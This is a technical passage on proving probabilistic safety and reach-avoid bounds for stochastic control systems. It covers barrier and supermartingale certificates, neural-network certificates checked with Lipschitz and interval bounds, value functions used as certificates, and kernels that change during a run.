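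Arrival can also be proved separately from avoidance. Cao and colleagues pair a barrier for avoidance with a second function whose expected value falls by at least ε at every safe state outside T. The barrier can be zero at the start, so this pair can certify p = 1. They also cite a theorem for processes that are certain to leave the safe states outside T eventually. For such processes, a bounded function v proves a reach-avoid probability of at least p if v ≥ p at the initial states, v ≤ 1 on T, v ≤ 0 on U, and v never exceeds its expected next value elsewhere. The expected value doesn't have to strictly increase, and whenever the claim is true, the reach-avoid probability itself is such a function.

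### Certificates for a deadline

The walk fails within nine steps with probability 0.44 percent. Under the barrier conditions, no function of the state alone gives a bound below 4.2 percent, because the bound also covers failures after step nine. For a deadline of H steps, the certificate must depend on the number n of steps left. It must satisfy V(s, n) ≥ 0 everywhere, V(s, n) ≥ 1 on U and, outside U and T, V(s, n) ≥ Σ_{s'} P_π(s' | s) V(s', n−1). The sequence V(s_t, H−t), stopped at U or T, is then a nonnegative supermartingale, so the probability of failing within H steps is at most V(s_0, H). The smallest such function is h_n from the recursion.

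A simple choice is V(s) + cn, where the expected value of V rises by at most c per step. If V is at least λ on U, the probability of failure within H steps is at most (V(s_0) + cH)/λ. *Formal Synthesis of Stochastic Systems via Control Barrier Certificates* uses functions of this kind to design controllers for tasks with a deadline, including keeping a simulated vehicle in its lane.

This handles the walk that continues after visiting 0. The function V(x) = 1.5^x − 1 rises in expectation only at state 0, where it rises by 0.2, so c = 0.2. From state 3, the bound is 7.7 percent for 10 steps and 39.5 percent for 100, and it exceeds 100 percent after 271 steps. It grows by 0.35 percentage points per step, while in the long run only about 0.13 percent of surviving runs fail at each step. The bound grows faster because it adds c at every step, although V rises in expectation only when the walk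 is at 0.

Mazouz and colleagues allow a different function for each number of steps left, n, and reverse the inequalities to get a lower bound on the probability of success. R(s, n) is at most 1 on T, at most 0 on U, and at most the expected value of R(s', n−1) elsewhere. R(s, 0) is at most 0 outside T. By induction, R(s, H) is at most the probability of reaching T safely within H steps. R doesn't need to strictly decrease, because a run that hasn't reached T by the deadline does not raise the bound.

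A solver searches for R among polynomials, proving a polynomial nonnegative by writing it as a sum of squares. A polynomial can't jump from 1 to 0 at the edge of T, so the conditions include some slack, which is subtracted from the final bound. In a 50-step example, polynomials of degree 6 certified a reach-avoid probability of 78 percent, while an earlier method with a single polynomial certified only 61 percent at degree 18. For a three-dimensional aircraft model, degree 6 certified 55 percent for 10 steps, 82 percent for 20 and 99 percent for 30. Simulations also gave 99 percent. Computing time rose from one minute to about 19 because each additional step requires another polynomial.

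Mazouz and colleagues also state a version that takes less computation because it uses one function R for all times, but its conditions omit the requirement that R be at most 0 outside T when no steps are left. For a process that never moves, a function with R = 1 at the start and R = 0 on U satisfies these conditions. It would give a lower bound of one on the reach-avoid probability, when the true value is zero. For an infinite horizon, the analyst can fix this by separately proving that the process leaves the safe states outside T. For a finite horizon, the analyst must also account for runs that are still in those states at the deadline.

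### Continuous time

A certificate for a sampled model doesn't rule out that the physical system enters the unsafe set between two time steps. Sampling can also change the dynamics. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2025) gives the example of a quantity that decays at a rate of 0.5 per unit of time. After one unit, 61 percent of its value remains on average, but a model that takes one step per unit gives 50 percent.

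They describe the system by a stochastic differential equation, dX = f(X) dt + g(X) dW, where f is the average rate of movement and W is a continuous random walk called a Wiener process. There is no next step over which to take an expected value, so the infinitesimal generator G takes its place. GV(x) is the rate at which the expected value of V changes when the process is at x. In one dimension,

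GV = f V′ + ½ g² V″.

The second term appears because noise moves the state by a distance of order √t in a short time t. The square of that distance is of order t, so the curvature of V changes its expected value by an amount of order t, as the average movement does.

The conditions are similar to those of a reach-avoid supermartingale. If V is nonnegative, at most α on the initial set and at least β on U, and if GV ≤ −ζ for some ζ > 0 wherever V ≤ β outside T, then the reach-avoid probability is at least 1 − α/β. The proof again stops the process and applies a maximal inequality like Ville's. Neustroev and colleagues also let ζ shrink over time if its integral over all time is infinite. If the process then had a positive probability of never stopping, the total expected decline in V would be infinite, which is impossible because V is nonnegative.

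A continuous version of the walk is dX = −0.2 dt + dW, with T at 0 and U at 10. For V(x) = e^(0.4x), the two terms of GV are −0.08V and +0.08V, which cancel, so V has no expected change. Starting from 3, the barrier bound is V(3)/V(10) = e^(−2.8), or 6.1 percent. Subtracting 1 from V makes it zero at T, and the same ratio then gives the exact failure probability, 4.3 percent.

Leaving out the curvature can reverse the conclusion. Neustroev and colleagues consider dX = 0.4X dt + σX dW, which grows exponentially if σ = 0. If σ = 1, the noise drives almost every run to zero. We can't show this with V(x) = x, because it has no curvature, so GV = 0.4x, which is positive. But V(x) = x^0.1 gives GV = (0.04 − 0.045) x^0.1, which is negative for every x > 0.

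Their theorem also covers systems that must stay in T after reaching it. For these, V must keep falling inside T until it reaches a lower level, so V would have to rise again before a run could leave T. They certified an inverted pendulum with random disturbances and a neural network controller, using a second neural network as V.

### Does every true bound have a certificate?

If a search finds no certificate, the bound may be false, or the conditions may be too strict for a safe system to meet. *Formal Synthesis of Stochastic Systems via Control Barrier Certificates* notes that a system may have no barrier certificate, and that no complete algorithm exists for finding one. A converse theorem guarantees that a certificate exists whenever the bound is true.

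Conversely, every true bound on the probability of failure over an infinite horizon has a certificate, because the failure probability h itself satisfies the barrier conditions with equality. This certificate is of little practical help, since h may have jumps and may be as hard to write down as the original problem was to solve.

Bounding the probability of arrival is harder because some runs may never end. Xue and Ong (2026), in *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification*, replace the strict decrease with a discount factor γ < 1. They require a bounded function v with v ≥ p on the initial set, v ≤ 1 on T, v ≤ 0 on U, and v(s) ≤ γ × (the expected next value of v) elsewhere. Applying the last inequality n times shows that v(s_0) is at most the probability of reaching T safely within n steps, plus a remainder of order γ^n. The remainder vanishes as n grows,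 so runs that never arrive contribute nothing to the bound.

If the true reach-avoid probability is strictly above p, a natural candidate for the certificate is E[γ^τ], where τ is the time of safe arrival and γ^∞ = 0. This approaches the reach-avoid probability as γ approaches 1, so it exceeds p for some γ < 1. In the earlier process, which ends safely with probability 0.099 and fails with probability 0.001 at each step, the candidate is 0.899 for γ = 0.99 and 0.980 for γ = 0.999. It stays below the true value of 0.99 for every γ < 1, which is why the theorem requires the true probability to be strictly above p.

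With many initial states, each may need its own γ, and these values could approach 1 without limit. Xue and Ong prove that a single γ suffices under four assumptions:

- For each fixed disturbance, the next state depends continuously on the present one.
- The safe and terminal sets are open, so they don't include their boundaries.
- The initial set lies in the safe set outside T, and is closed and bounded.
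- The reach-avoid probability exceeds p at every initial state.

If a run reaches T safely under a given sequence of disturbances, then by continuity and openness, runs from nearby states also do, in no more steps. A value of γ that works at one initial state therefore works throughout a small neighbourhood of that state. Finitely many such neighbourhoods cover the initial set, and the largest of their γ values works for the whole set.

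In a two-dimensional example, the lowest reach-avoid probability over the sampled initial states was 84.45 percent in simulation. A search over polynomials of degree 8 couldn't certify 70 percent. With γ = 0.9999, degree 10 was enough for 75 percent and degree 14 for 80 percent, while 83 percent required degree 20 and γ = 0.999. With γ = 0.9, the search failed at every threshold and degree tested. An equivalent condition replaces γ with a bounded auxiliary function w and requires v to be at most the expected increase of w. This avoids having to guess γ, and it certified 80 percent at degree 12.

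The certificate in this theorem may still have jumps, and continuous functions can't approximate a jump closely everywhere. Xue (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification*, proves that a continuous certificate, and even a polynomial one, exists if the noise spreads the next state out enough and one step from the safe set always leads into some fixed bounded region. Enough spread means that any set of sufficiently small volume has a small probability of containing the next state, uniformly over all safe states outside T.

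These assumptions exclude some common models. Gaussian noise added to the state violates the bounded-region assumption because it is unbounded. A pendulum whose noise affects only its angular velocity can violate the spreading assumption. In a simple discrete-time model, its next angle is determined by the current state and control, so the next state lies with probability one on a line, which has zero area. Such systems may still have a polynomial certificate, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one.

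For polynomial systems that meet the assumptions, Xue proves that a sum-of-squares search succeeds at some finite degree whenever the reach-avoid probability exceeds p throughout the initial set. The theorem gives no upper limit on that degree, so a failed search at degree 20 doesn't show that the bound is false.

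## How are certificates learned and checked for neural-network controllers?

The certificates in the previous section were short formulas such as 1.5^x. Such formulas are usually too hard to guess for a system with a neural-network controller, and a sum-of-squares search needs polynomial dynamics, which most networks don't produce. Researchers therefore train a second neural network as the certificate V. Training only reduces V's violations of the certificate conditions at sampled states, so a separate program must prove that V satisfies them at every state.

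Žikelić and colleagues learn and check the certificate V in a loop. A learner adjusts V and usually the controller too. A verifier then tries to prove that V is a reach-avoid supermartingale for the required probability p. If the proof fails, the verifier returns the states where it failed, and the learner trains on them. The loop repeats until the proof succeeds or time runs out.

### The training loss

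Reinforcement learning first gives the controller a reasonable starting point, with a reward of 1 in the terminal set and −1 in the unsafe set. The learner then minimises a loss that adds up the violations of the conditions:

- on the initial set, the largest excess of V(s) over 1;
- on the unsafe set, the largest shortfall of V(s) below 1/(1 − p);
- outside the terminal set, the average of max{0, (1/N) Σ_i V(f(s, π(s), w_i)) − V(s) + τK}.

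The last term in the list uses N random disturbances w_i to estimate the expected next value of V, and τK is a margin that the verifier needs. This term depends on both networks, so gradient descent can reduce it by changing V or the controller. Another term penalises weights that make either network steep, since steep networks need a larger margin. Nonnegativity needs no term because the last layer of V applies ln(1 + e^x), which is always positive.

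A loss of zero is not a proof. It covers finitely many states and replaces each expected value with an average over samples.

### From grid points to all states

The verifier checks the expected decrease only at grid points, but requires a margin there large enough to cover the states in between.

The size of the margin depends on Lipschitz constants. A function g has Lipschitz constant L_g if moving its input by a distance d changes its output by at most L_g × d, where distance means the sum of the absolute differences over all coordinates. Let L_f, L_π and L_V be the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics, the controller and the certificate. Suppose every state lies within distance τ (the mesh size) of some grid point.

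Take any state s and a grid point s̃ within τ of it. The controller's actions at the two states differ by at most L_π τ, so state and action together differ by at most (L_π + 1)τ. Under the same disturbance, the next states differ by at most L_f (L_π + 1)τ, and the values of V there by at most L_V L_f (L_π + 1)τ. This holds for every disturbance and therefore also for the expected values. The current values V(s) and V(s̃) differ by at most L_V τ. Moving from s̃ to s can thus reduce the expected decrease by at most τK, where

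K = L_V (L_f (L_π + 1) + 1).

If the expected decrease exceeds τK at every grid point, the smallest excess is some ε > 0, because the grid is finite. The expected decrease is then at least ε at every state, as the condition requires.

Suppose L_V = 10, L_f = 1.5 and L_π = 5. Then K = 10 × (1.5 × 6 + 1) = 100. If V falls by 0.1 in expectation at the grid points, the mesh must be below 0.1/100 = 0.001. In two dimensions, this means a grid spacing of about 0.001, so a unit square needs about a million points. In six dimensions, the spacing must be three times finer because the distance adds up over more coordinates, so a unit cube needs about 3,000^6, or 7 × 10^20, points. At a million checks per second, the two-dimensional check takes one second and the six-dimensional check takes about 23 million years.

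### Bounds inside a cell

To check the conditions on the initial and unsafe sets, the verifier bounds the highest or lowest value of V in each grid cell that touches the set. It does this with interval arithmetic, which passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, then 2x − y lies between −1 and 2. A ReLU unit, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns this into a range from 0 to 2. Repeating this layer by layer gives a range that is certain to contain every value of V in the cell. The range may be too wide because the method ignores how quantities depend on each other. For example, it gives x − x a range from −1 to 1, although x − x is always 0.

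The expected next value of V generally has no formula when V and the controller are networks, so the verifier computes an upper bound. It divides the possible disturbances into cells, bounds the next value of V from above in each cell, multiplies each bound by the cell's probability and adds up the results. For example, let w be uniform between −1 and 1 and let the next value of V be w². The true expected value is 1/3. Four equal cells give an upper bound of 0.625, 20 cells give 0.385 and 200 cells give 0.338. Any overestimate uses up part of the margin, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of disturbance variables.

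### Counterexamples and refinement

In the first version of the loop, the verifier passed violating grid points to the learner and used a finer grid in the next round. Badings and colleagues separate two causes of failure. If V breaks the condition itself at a grid point, a finer grid cannot help, so the learner must change V or the controller. If V satisfies the condition there but lacks the extra margin, the verifier splits only that cell and checks only the new pieces, whose size depends on how much margin is missing.

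### The first results

Žikelić and colleagues tested the loop on three tasks with two state variables each: a linear system with limits on its actions, an inverted pendulum, and steering to a target past two obstacles. Both networks had two hidden layers of 128 units, and each run was limited to three hours. The comparison method trained V only to prove arrival. It then rescaled V to be at most 1 on the initial set and calculated a bound from the lowest value of V on the unsafe set.

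| Task | Certified, V trained for arrival only | Certified, V trained for both |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 83.4% | 93.3% |
| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| Collision avoidance | failed | 90.4% |

The bound for the pendulum is weak because the function was trained only to decrease towards the target, and this training did not require it to be high on the unsafe set.

A second experiment started from poorly trained controllers, with 20 rounds of reinforcement learning instead of 100. When the controller was frozen and only V was trained, the loop timed out on all three tasks. When the learner could also change the controller, it certified 96.7 percent on the linear system after four rounds of the loop and 80.9 percent on collision avoidance after three, but still failed on the pendulum after seven. The loop can repair some bad controllers, but it needs a decent starting point.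 The failures with frozen controllers are harder to interpret, since those controllers may have been unsafe.

### Logarithmic certificates

A threshold of 90 percent allows one failed run in ten. Higher thresholds require a steeper V, because V must climb from at most 1 on the initial set to at least 1/(1 − p) on the unsafe set. If the two sets are a distance D apart, then

L_V ≥ (1/(1 − p) − 1) / D.

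For D = 1, this is 9 when p = 0.9 and almost a million when p = 0.999999. The margin can't grow to match, because V is at most 1 at an initial state outside the terminal set and is never negative. Its expected decrease there is therefore at most 1, so the mesh must be below 1/K. With K above a million, a uniform grid on a unit square needs more than 10^12 points.

Badings and colleagues instead train a network to represent the logarithm of the certificate. The logarithm only has to rise from 0 to ln(1/(1 − p)), which is 13.8 for p = 0.999999. In the random walk, the certificate 1.5^x rises by 19 between states 9 and 10, while its logarithm rises by 0.405 at every step.

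If V now stands for the logarithm, the decrease condition becomes

ln E[exp V(next state)] ≤ V(s) − ε.

Moving from a grid point to a nearby state raises each possible next value of V by at most δ, so it multiplies each value of exp V by at most e^δ. The expected value of exp V therefore also grows by a factor of at most e^δ, and its logarithm rises by at most δ. This lets the verifier use the constant K of V, which is flatter than exp V, instead of the constant of exp V.

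In an example adapted from theirs, p = 0.9999, the logarithmic certificate V has K = 20, and the mesh is 0.001. At a grid point where V = 5, the original certificate exp V is 148.4. The logarithmic check requires the expected next value of exp V to be below e^(5 − 0.02) = 145.5. The ordinary check uses a constant 10,000 times larger than K, so it requires this value to be below 148.4 − 200 = −51.6, which is impossible for a nonnegative function. To allow the same expected next value as the logarithmic check, the ordinary check would need a mesh more than 60 times finer.

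The check also improves if the Lipschitz constants themselves are less pessimistic. Computing the exact constant of a large network is intractable, so verifiers use upper bounds, usually the product of one bound per layer. For the small network

ReLU(4x − y) + 2 ReLU(y − x),

the first layer amplifies a change by at most 5 and the second by at most 2, which gives 10. But the first unit, which reacts most strongly to x, enters the output with weight 1 instead of 2. Taking this into account gives 4 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 6. A further refinement treats ReLU as the average of x and |x| and lowers the bound to 4. This is exact, because the output changes at rate 4 in x when only the first unit is active.

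Badings and colleagues tested thresholds from 80 to 99.9999 percent and counted a threshold as verified if at least eight of ten runs with different random seeds finished within 30 minutes. The baseline is their own implementation of the earlier method, and the times are averages.

| Task, two state variables | Highest threshold, baseline | Highest threshold, new method |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 99.9% (699 s) | 99.9999% (42 s) |
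| Linear system, harder layout | none | 99.9999% (175 s) |
| Inverted pendulum | 80% (721 s) | 99.9999% (137 s) |
| Collision avoidance | 80% (252 s) | 99.9999% (137 s) |

The new method also verified 99.9999 percent for a linear system with three state variables, in 454 seconds. For a robot moving in a plane, also with three state variables, it verified 99.99 percent in 400 seconds but failed at 99.9999 percent. In preliminary tests with four state variables, it verified 99.99 percent within 90 minutes in only five of ten runs.

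These times include changes to the controller, so the proof applies to the network at the end of the loop. Most runs still succeeded at 99.9999 percent when the starting controllers came from four other reinforcement-learning algorithms, but no single choice of training settings worked for every task. Training the starting controller for longer with reinforcement learning tended to make verification slightly slower, and some of the longest-trained controllers could not be verified in time.

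### Splitting a task into stages

*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) describes a task in which a point must cross a square of nine rooms from one corner to the opposite one without touching a wall, while random noise disturbs each step. A controller trained for the whole route sometimes hit a wall, and the original loop found no certificate, even though the task has only two dimensions.

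One method trains a separate controller and certificate for each move between rooms. Every stage must end in a small region at the centre of a room, and the next certificate must hold from every state in that region. The stages' probabilities of success then multiply. The combined controller must track which stage it is in, so the stage becomes part of the state.

With up to four hours per stage, the loop certified nine moves, with probabilities between 57.7 and 75.1 percent. The best route used three of them, at 72.3, 61.5 and 74.5 percent, giving a certified probability of 33.0 percent for the whole task. None of the combined controller's plotted runs touched a wall, so the bound may be far below the true probability. Multiplying the stage probabilities makes the bound looser with each added stage, and ten stages at 90 percent each would give only 35 percent.

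The same paper therefore tightens each certificate's bound. Let λ be the value that V must reach on the unsafe set. If V falls by at least ε in expectation wherever V ≤ λ, then its expected next value is at most γV, with γ = 1 − ε/λ, so the sequence V(s_t)/γ^t, stopped as before, is also a supermartingale. If V can't climb from 1 to λ in fewer than N steps, a failing run must bring this new sequence to at least λ/γ^N, which by Ville's inequality has probability at most γ^N/λ. For example, if λ = 100, γ = 0.99 and V can rise by at most 0.5 per step, then N is 198 and the bound on the probability of failure drops from 1 percent to 0.14 percent.

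### Training on the bounds

In continuous time, the verifier bounds the infinitesimal generator of V instead of the expected next value of V. It therefore needs no grid over the disturbances, but V must be smooth, which rules out ReLU units. Neustroev and colleagues trained V at sampled states and regularly ran an interval check over all cells. An average run needed about three checks of 15 seconds each on the pendulum, and about 11 checks of 21 seconds each on a two-dimensional geometric Brownian motion, in which the noise is proportional to the state. The controllers were fixed in both cases.

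*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, February 2026) combines learning and verification. Its loss adds up the worst violation that the interval bounds allow in each cell, rather than violations at sampled states. The bounds are formulas in the network's weights, so gradient descent can reduce them directly. A loss of zero proves that the conditions hold in every cell. During training, the program splits the cells with the largest violations and merges neighbouring cells that satisfy the conditions easily.

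All the systems in the following table have a certified reach-avoid probability of 95 percent.

| System | State variables | Controller | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | given | 9,227 | 7 min |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 2 | given | 607 | 14 s |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 3 | given | 7,319 | 11 min |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 4 | given | 61,228 | 71 min |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 5 | given | 342,208 | 32 h |
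| Inverted pendulum | 2 | trained with V | 3,944 | 5 min |
| Geometric Brownian motion, shifted goal | 2 | trained with V | 1,681 | 6 min |
| Lorenz system (chaotic) | 3 | trained with V | 68,502 | 3.9 h |
| XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft | 3 | trained with V | 167,411 | 23 h |

The earlier method was faster on the pendulum, at about two minutes, but it ran out of memory on the three-dimensional Brownian motion with more than 434,000 cells. In simulation, the four controllers trained together with V succeeded in every run.

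Kong and colleagues also reached ten dimensions, by not checking the conditions over the whole state space. They trained V as usual, then adjusted only its last layer with a linear programme that imposed the conditions at a million random states. This took 94 seconds and gave a reach-avoid probability of 99.9994 percent, provided that the conditions hold everywhere. The sampling theorem uses the same formula as the earlier linear programme with random constraints. It guarantees only, with confidence 1 − 10^(−9), that the conditions fail on at most 0.013 percent of the state space if the samples are uniform. In ten dimensions, a cube 41 percent as wide as the state space in every direction has that volume. A run could easily pass through such a region, so the 99.9994 percent is not a proven bound.

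### The size of the certified systems

The largest system with a full proof in these experiments has five state variables, and its average movement is linear in the state. For nonlinear systems with neural-network controllers, the reliable results cover at most three state variables. The controllers are also small. A network with two inputs, one output and two hidden layers of 128 units has about 17,000 weights, or about 34,000 with a third hidden layer.

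The number of state variables limits the method more than the number of weights does, because checking one cell takes little computation but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. In the Brownian-motion experiments, each added variable multiplied the run time by 7 to 46. The state of the InnoCube satellite has at least nine variables. Even if each variable after the fifth multiplied the run time by only 7, a proof for nine variables would take about seven years on the same computer.

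### Value functions as certificates

Reinforcement learning often trains a second network to estimate the controller's value function, the expected sum of future rewards with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. In May 2026, Abate, Contro and colleagues proved in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that with suitable rewards this function already contains a certificate.

The simplest case is a process that almost surely reaches T and then stays there. Let the reward be 1 at every step in T and 0 elsewhere. The value of a state is then E[γ^τ]/(1 − γ), where τ is the time of arrival. This is the discounted quantity from the converse theorem of Xue and Ong, up to a constant factor. The certificate is

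W(s) = 1/(1 − γ) − value(s).

W is nonnegative and is zero on T. Outside T there is no immediate reward, so the value of s equals γ times the expected value of the next state. The value therefore rises and W falls in expectation. If the expected time to reach T is at most H steps from every state, the expected decrease in W is at least γ^(H−1) per step.

The theorem also gives certificates for more complicated tasks, such as repeatedly visiting two regions while avoiding a third, but only if the controller succeeds with probability one.

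Abate and colleagues tested the idea on a 20-by-20 grid world in which a third of moves go sideways. For each of eight tasks, they took one controller that succeeds with probability one and one that doesn't, and computed the values exactly by solving linear equations. The certificate conditions held for all eight successful controllers and failed for the other eight, whose success probabilities ranged from 2 to 83 percent.

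They left neural networks and continuous states to future work. A trained value network is only approximately correct, so it would still have to pass a check like the ones above, and its errors could easily exceed the guaranteed decrease per step. With γ = 0.99 and arrival times of up to 500 steps, that decrease is only about 0.007, while the values range up to 100.

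## Why can a guarantee for one fixed kernel fail when the kernel varies?

The proofs in the previous sections assume that one closed-loop kernel governs every step of a run. If the kernel changes during the run, the process can fail with certainty even though each kernel alone has a failure probability of zero.

A process with four states is enough to show this. It starts at A and moves without randomness, following one of two kernels:

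| Current state | Next state, kernel 1 | Next state, kernel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | terminal state |
| B | terminal state | unsafe state |

Under kernel 1, the process goes from A to B and then ends safely. Under kernel 2, it starts at A and ends safely after one step. But if kernel 1 applies at the first step and kernel 2 at the second, the process goes from A to B and then to the unsafe state.

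The two kernels might come from two versions of a learned controller. Version 1 takes a route through B and leaves B safely. Version 2 takes a direct route that avoids B, so its bad choice at B does no harm. An engineer who verifies each version from A finds no fault in either, but switching from version 1 to version 2 while the system is at B causes a failure. A guarantee from A does not cover states that the process cannot reach from A under the same kernel, and a different kernel may already have taken the process to one of them.

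### Static and dynamic uncertainty

An analyst who doesn't know the kernel exactly can work with a family of kernels that contains every kernel the true one might be. The worst case depends on both the family and whether the kernel can change during a run. Under static uncertainty, one unknown kernel from the family applies throughout the run, while under dynamic uncertainty, a different one may apply at each step. For the two kernels above, the highest failure probability from A is 0 under static uncertainty and 1 under dynamic uncertainty.

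Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, trace these terms to a 2005 paper by Iyengar. *Satisfiability Bounds for ω-regular Properties in Interval-valued Markov Chains* (2018) uses different names. It starts from an interval Markov chain, which gives only a lower and an upper limit for each transition probability. It calls the chain an "uncertain Markov chain" if the environment picks one set of probabilities at the start, and an "interval Markov decision process" if it picks again at every step.

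A bound that holds under dynamic uncertainty also holds under static uncertainty, because dynamic uncertainty includes the case in which the kernel never changes. A bound that holds under static uncertainty can be far too low under dynamic uncertainty, as the example shows, but some forms of switching are less harmful than the worst one. If a fair coin selects the kernel before each step, the process fails only when the coin selects kernel 1 and then kernel 2, which has probability 25 percent. This random switching is equivalent to a single fixed kernel that averages the two. A fixed mixture with weight q on kernel 1 fails with probability q(1 − q), which is at most 25 percent. Adding all such mixtures to the family therefore raises the static worst case from 0 to 25 percent, which is still below the dynamic worst case of 100 percent.

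### Rectangular families

A kernel has one row for each state and action, and each row is the distribution of the next state. A family of kernels is rectangular if each row can vary independently of the others. Interval Markov chains have this property because the limits on one row don't restrict the others. The two-kernel family doesn't have it because a kernel that moves the process from A to B must also move it from B to the terminal state.

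The smallest rectangular family that contains a given family is its rectangular hull. For the two kernels, the hull contains every combination of a row for A with a row for B:

| Next state from A | Next state from B | Failure probability from A |
|---|---|---|
| B | terminal | 0 |
| terminal | unsafe | 0 |
| terminal | terminal | 0 |
| B | unsafe | 1 |

The last kernel is not in the original family, but it is fixed and does in every run what switching from kernel 1 to kernel 2 did. More generally, if the controller is stationary and the switching can depend on the current state and action, the worst case over all switching equals the worst case over fixed kernels in the hull. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) proves this for discounted rewards.

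Choosing the kernel is a control problem whose objective is to make the outcome as bad as possible. The actions at each state are the rows that the family allows there. Without a deadline, the most harmful choice of row depends only on the current state, so switching rows over time can do no more harm than the worst fixed choice of one row per state, which is a kernel in the hull.

If the family is already rectangular, it equals its own hull, so static and dynamic uncertainty have the same worst case for every stationary controller. Iyengar proved this for discounted rewards. Suilen and colleagues credit the corresponding result for reachability in interval Markov chains to Chen, Han and Kwiatkowska (2013), in *On the complexity of model checking interval-valued discrete time Markov chains*. *Reachability in Parametric Interval Markov Chains using Constraints* (2017) states this result as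 an equivalence, in which a given bound on the probability of reaching a set can be met by transition probabilities chosen once and for all if and only if it can be met by probabilities that can change at every step. The result also covers the failure probability, because if the process stays in the terminal set once it arrives, reaching the unsafe set at all means reaching it before the terminal set.

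The hull can overstate the danger if the switching doesn't depend on the current state. Suppose the process is at X or Y with equal probability. Under one kernel, X leads to failure and Y to a safe end, and under the other kernel it is the reverse. A switching rule that observes the state can always choose the kernel that leads to failure, and the hull contains a kernel with the same effect. But if the kernel is chosen before the state is known, the process fails with probability one half under either kernel. Often, though, a schedule fixed in advance gives as high a failure probability as switching that observes the state. This happens in the four-state example whenever kernel 2 replaces kernel 1 after one step, whatever the reason for the change.

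### A deadline can separate the two

Even for a rectangular family, static and dynamic uncertainty can give different answers over a finite horizon. Take a process with one state besides the unsafe and terminal states, and two possible rows for it:

- "gamble", which leads to the unsafe state with probability 0.5 and to the terminal state with probability 0.5;
- "wait", which leads to the unsafe state with probability 0.1 and otherwise changes nothing.

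The family contains both rows and all their mixtures. Over 10 steps, the probability of failure is 0.5 if the kernel always uses the gambling row and 1 − 0.9^10, or about 0.651, if it always uses the waiting row. The worst fixed mixture puts about 4 percent of its weight on the gambling row and has a failure probability of 0.655.

If the kernel can change, the worst case is to wait for nine steps and gamble at the last. The process then ends safely only if it survives all nine waiting steps and the gamble goes well, so it fails with probability

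1 − 0.5 × 0.9^9 ≈ 0.806.

Gambling early is wasteful because it gives the process an even chance of escaping. At the last step, there are no later chances of failure to lose, and gambling is five times as likely as waiting to cause a failure. A fixed kernel can't wait at first and then gamble at the last step. Without a deadline, the gap between fixed and varying kernels disappears, since a kernel that always waits eventually fails with probability 1.

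If the state includes a clock, the same difference can be seen as a failure of rectangularity. An original state with ten steps left and that state with one step left are then two different states, and a rectangular family would allow a different row at each. Static uncertainty requires the same row at both, so it links rows across time, much as the two-kernel family links them across states.

The choice between static and dynamic uncertainty can also change which controller looks best. Course slides from PRISM, a program for checking probabilistic models, describe a process that should be in a goal state after exactly two steps. One plan succeeds with probability p₁(1 − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the values of the same transition probability at two different steps, and both lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Another plan succeeds with a known probability of 0.2. If the transition probability can change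 between steps, the first plan guarantees only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the second is better. If it can't change, the first plan guarantees 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and is better.

Memory in the controller has the same effect as a clock. The network that turned the InnoCube satellite takes the previous second's data as input, so that data belongs to the state. But the stored data doesn't affect how the satellite responds to a torque. If the physics is fixed but unknown, the rows for two states that differ only in the stored data therefore describe the same physical response to the same torque. This means the family isn't rectangular, and Iyengar's result doesn't apply to it. Suilen and colleagues report that even when the family is rectangular, static and dynamic uncertainty can differ if the controller can't observe the full state.

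### One certificate for every kernel

The barrier bound extends to a changing kernel if a single certificate works for the whole family.

Let F be a family of closed-loop kernels. As before, V must be nonnegative everywhere and at least λ > 0 on U, but now its expected value must not rise under any member of the family:

Σ_{s'} P(s' | s) V(s') ≤ V(s) for every kernel P in F and every state s outside U and T.

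Suppose that at each step t the next state has the distribution P_t(· | s_t), where P_t is a member of F whose choice depends only on what has happened up to step t. Then

Pr(τ_U < τ_T) ≤ V(s_0) / λ.

The earlier proof still works because, given the past up to step t, P_t is a particular member of F, so the expected value of V at the next state is at most V(s_t). The stopped sequence is therefore a nonnegative supermartingale, and Ville's inequality gives the bound.

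The proof does not use the Markov property, so the choice of P_t may depend on all earlier states and actions, earlier kernels, a timetable, or everything a learning algorithm has stored. The choice may also be random, provided that the random draw carries no information about the next disturbance.

Without this last restriction, the guarantee can fail. Consider a walk between 0 and 10 in which a fair coin w, equal to 1 or −1, determines each step. One rule moves the walk from x to x + w, and another moves it to x − w. Both rules have the same kernel, and V(x) = x has no expected change under it, so a walk from 3 reaches 10 before 0 with probability at most 30 percent. But if the choice of rule can depend on the current value of w, a switch can make every step go up, and the walk then reaches 10 with certainty. A similar problem can arise in an aircraft if a sensor detects a gust and triggers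 a change of control mode before the gust takes effect. If the model treats that gust as a new disturbance, independent of the past, the mode change depends on a future disturbance. To restore the guarantee, the analyst can include the measured gust in the state.

### Why separate certificates are not enough

In the four-state example, each kernel has its own certificate that proves a failure probability of zero from A. The certificate for kernel 1, V₁, is 1 at the unsafe state and 0 everywhere else. The certificate for kernel 2, V₂, is 1 at the unsafe state and at B, and 0 at A and the terminal state. V₁ doesn't work for kernel 2 because kernel 2 moves the process from B, where V₁ is 0, to the unsafe state, where V₁ is 1. V₂ doesn't work for kernel 1 because kernel 1 moves the process from A, where V₂ is 0, to B, where V₂ is 1.

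Choosing a different function cannot restore the guarantee. A common certificate V must have V(B) at least as large as its value at the unsafe state under kernel 2, and V(A) at least as large as V(B) under kernel 1. The bound V(A)/λ is therefore at least 1, as it must be because switching between the kernels can make failure certain.

If the kernel is static, separate certificates are enough. Each one bounds the failure probability for its own kernel, so the largest bound covers the whole family. A common certificate may not give a bound this tight, because its conditions apply to one row at a time. Any function that satisfies them for every kernel in F also satisfies them for every combination of rows, and so for the entire hull.

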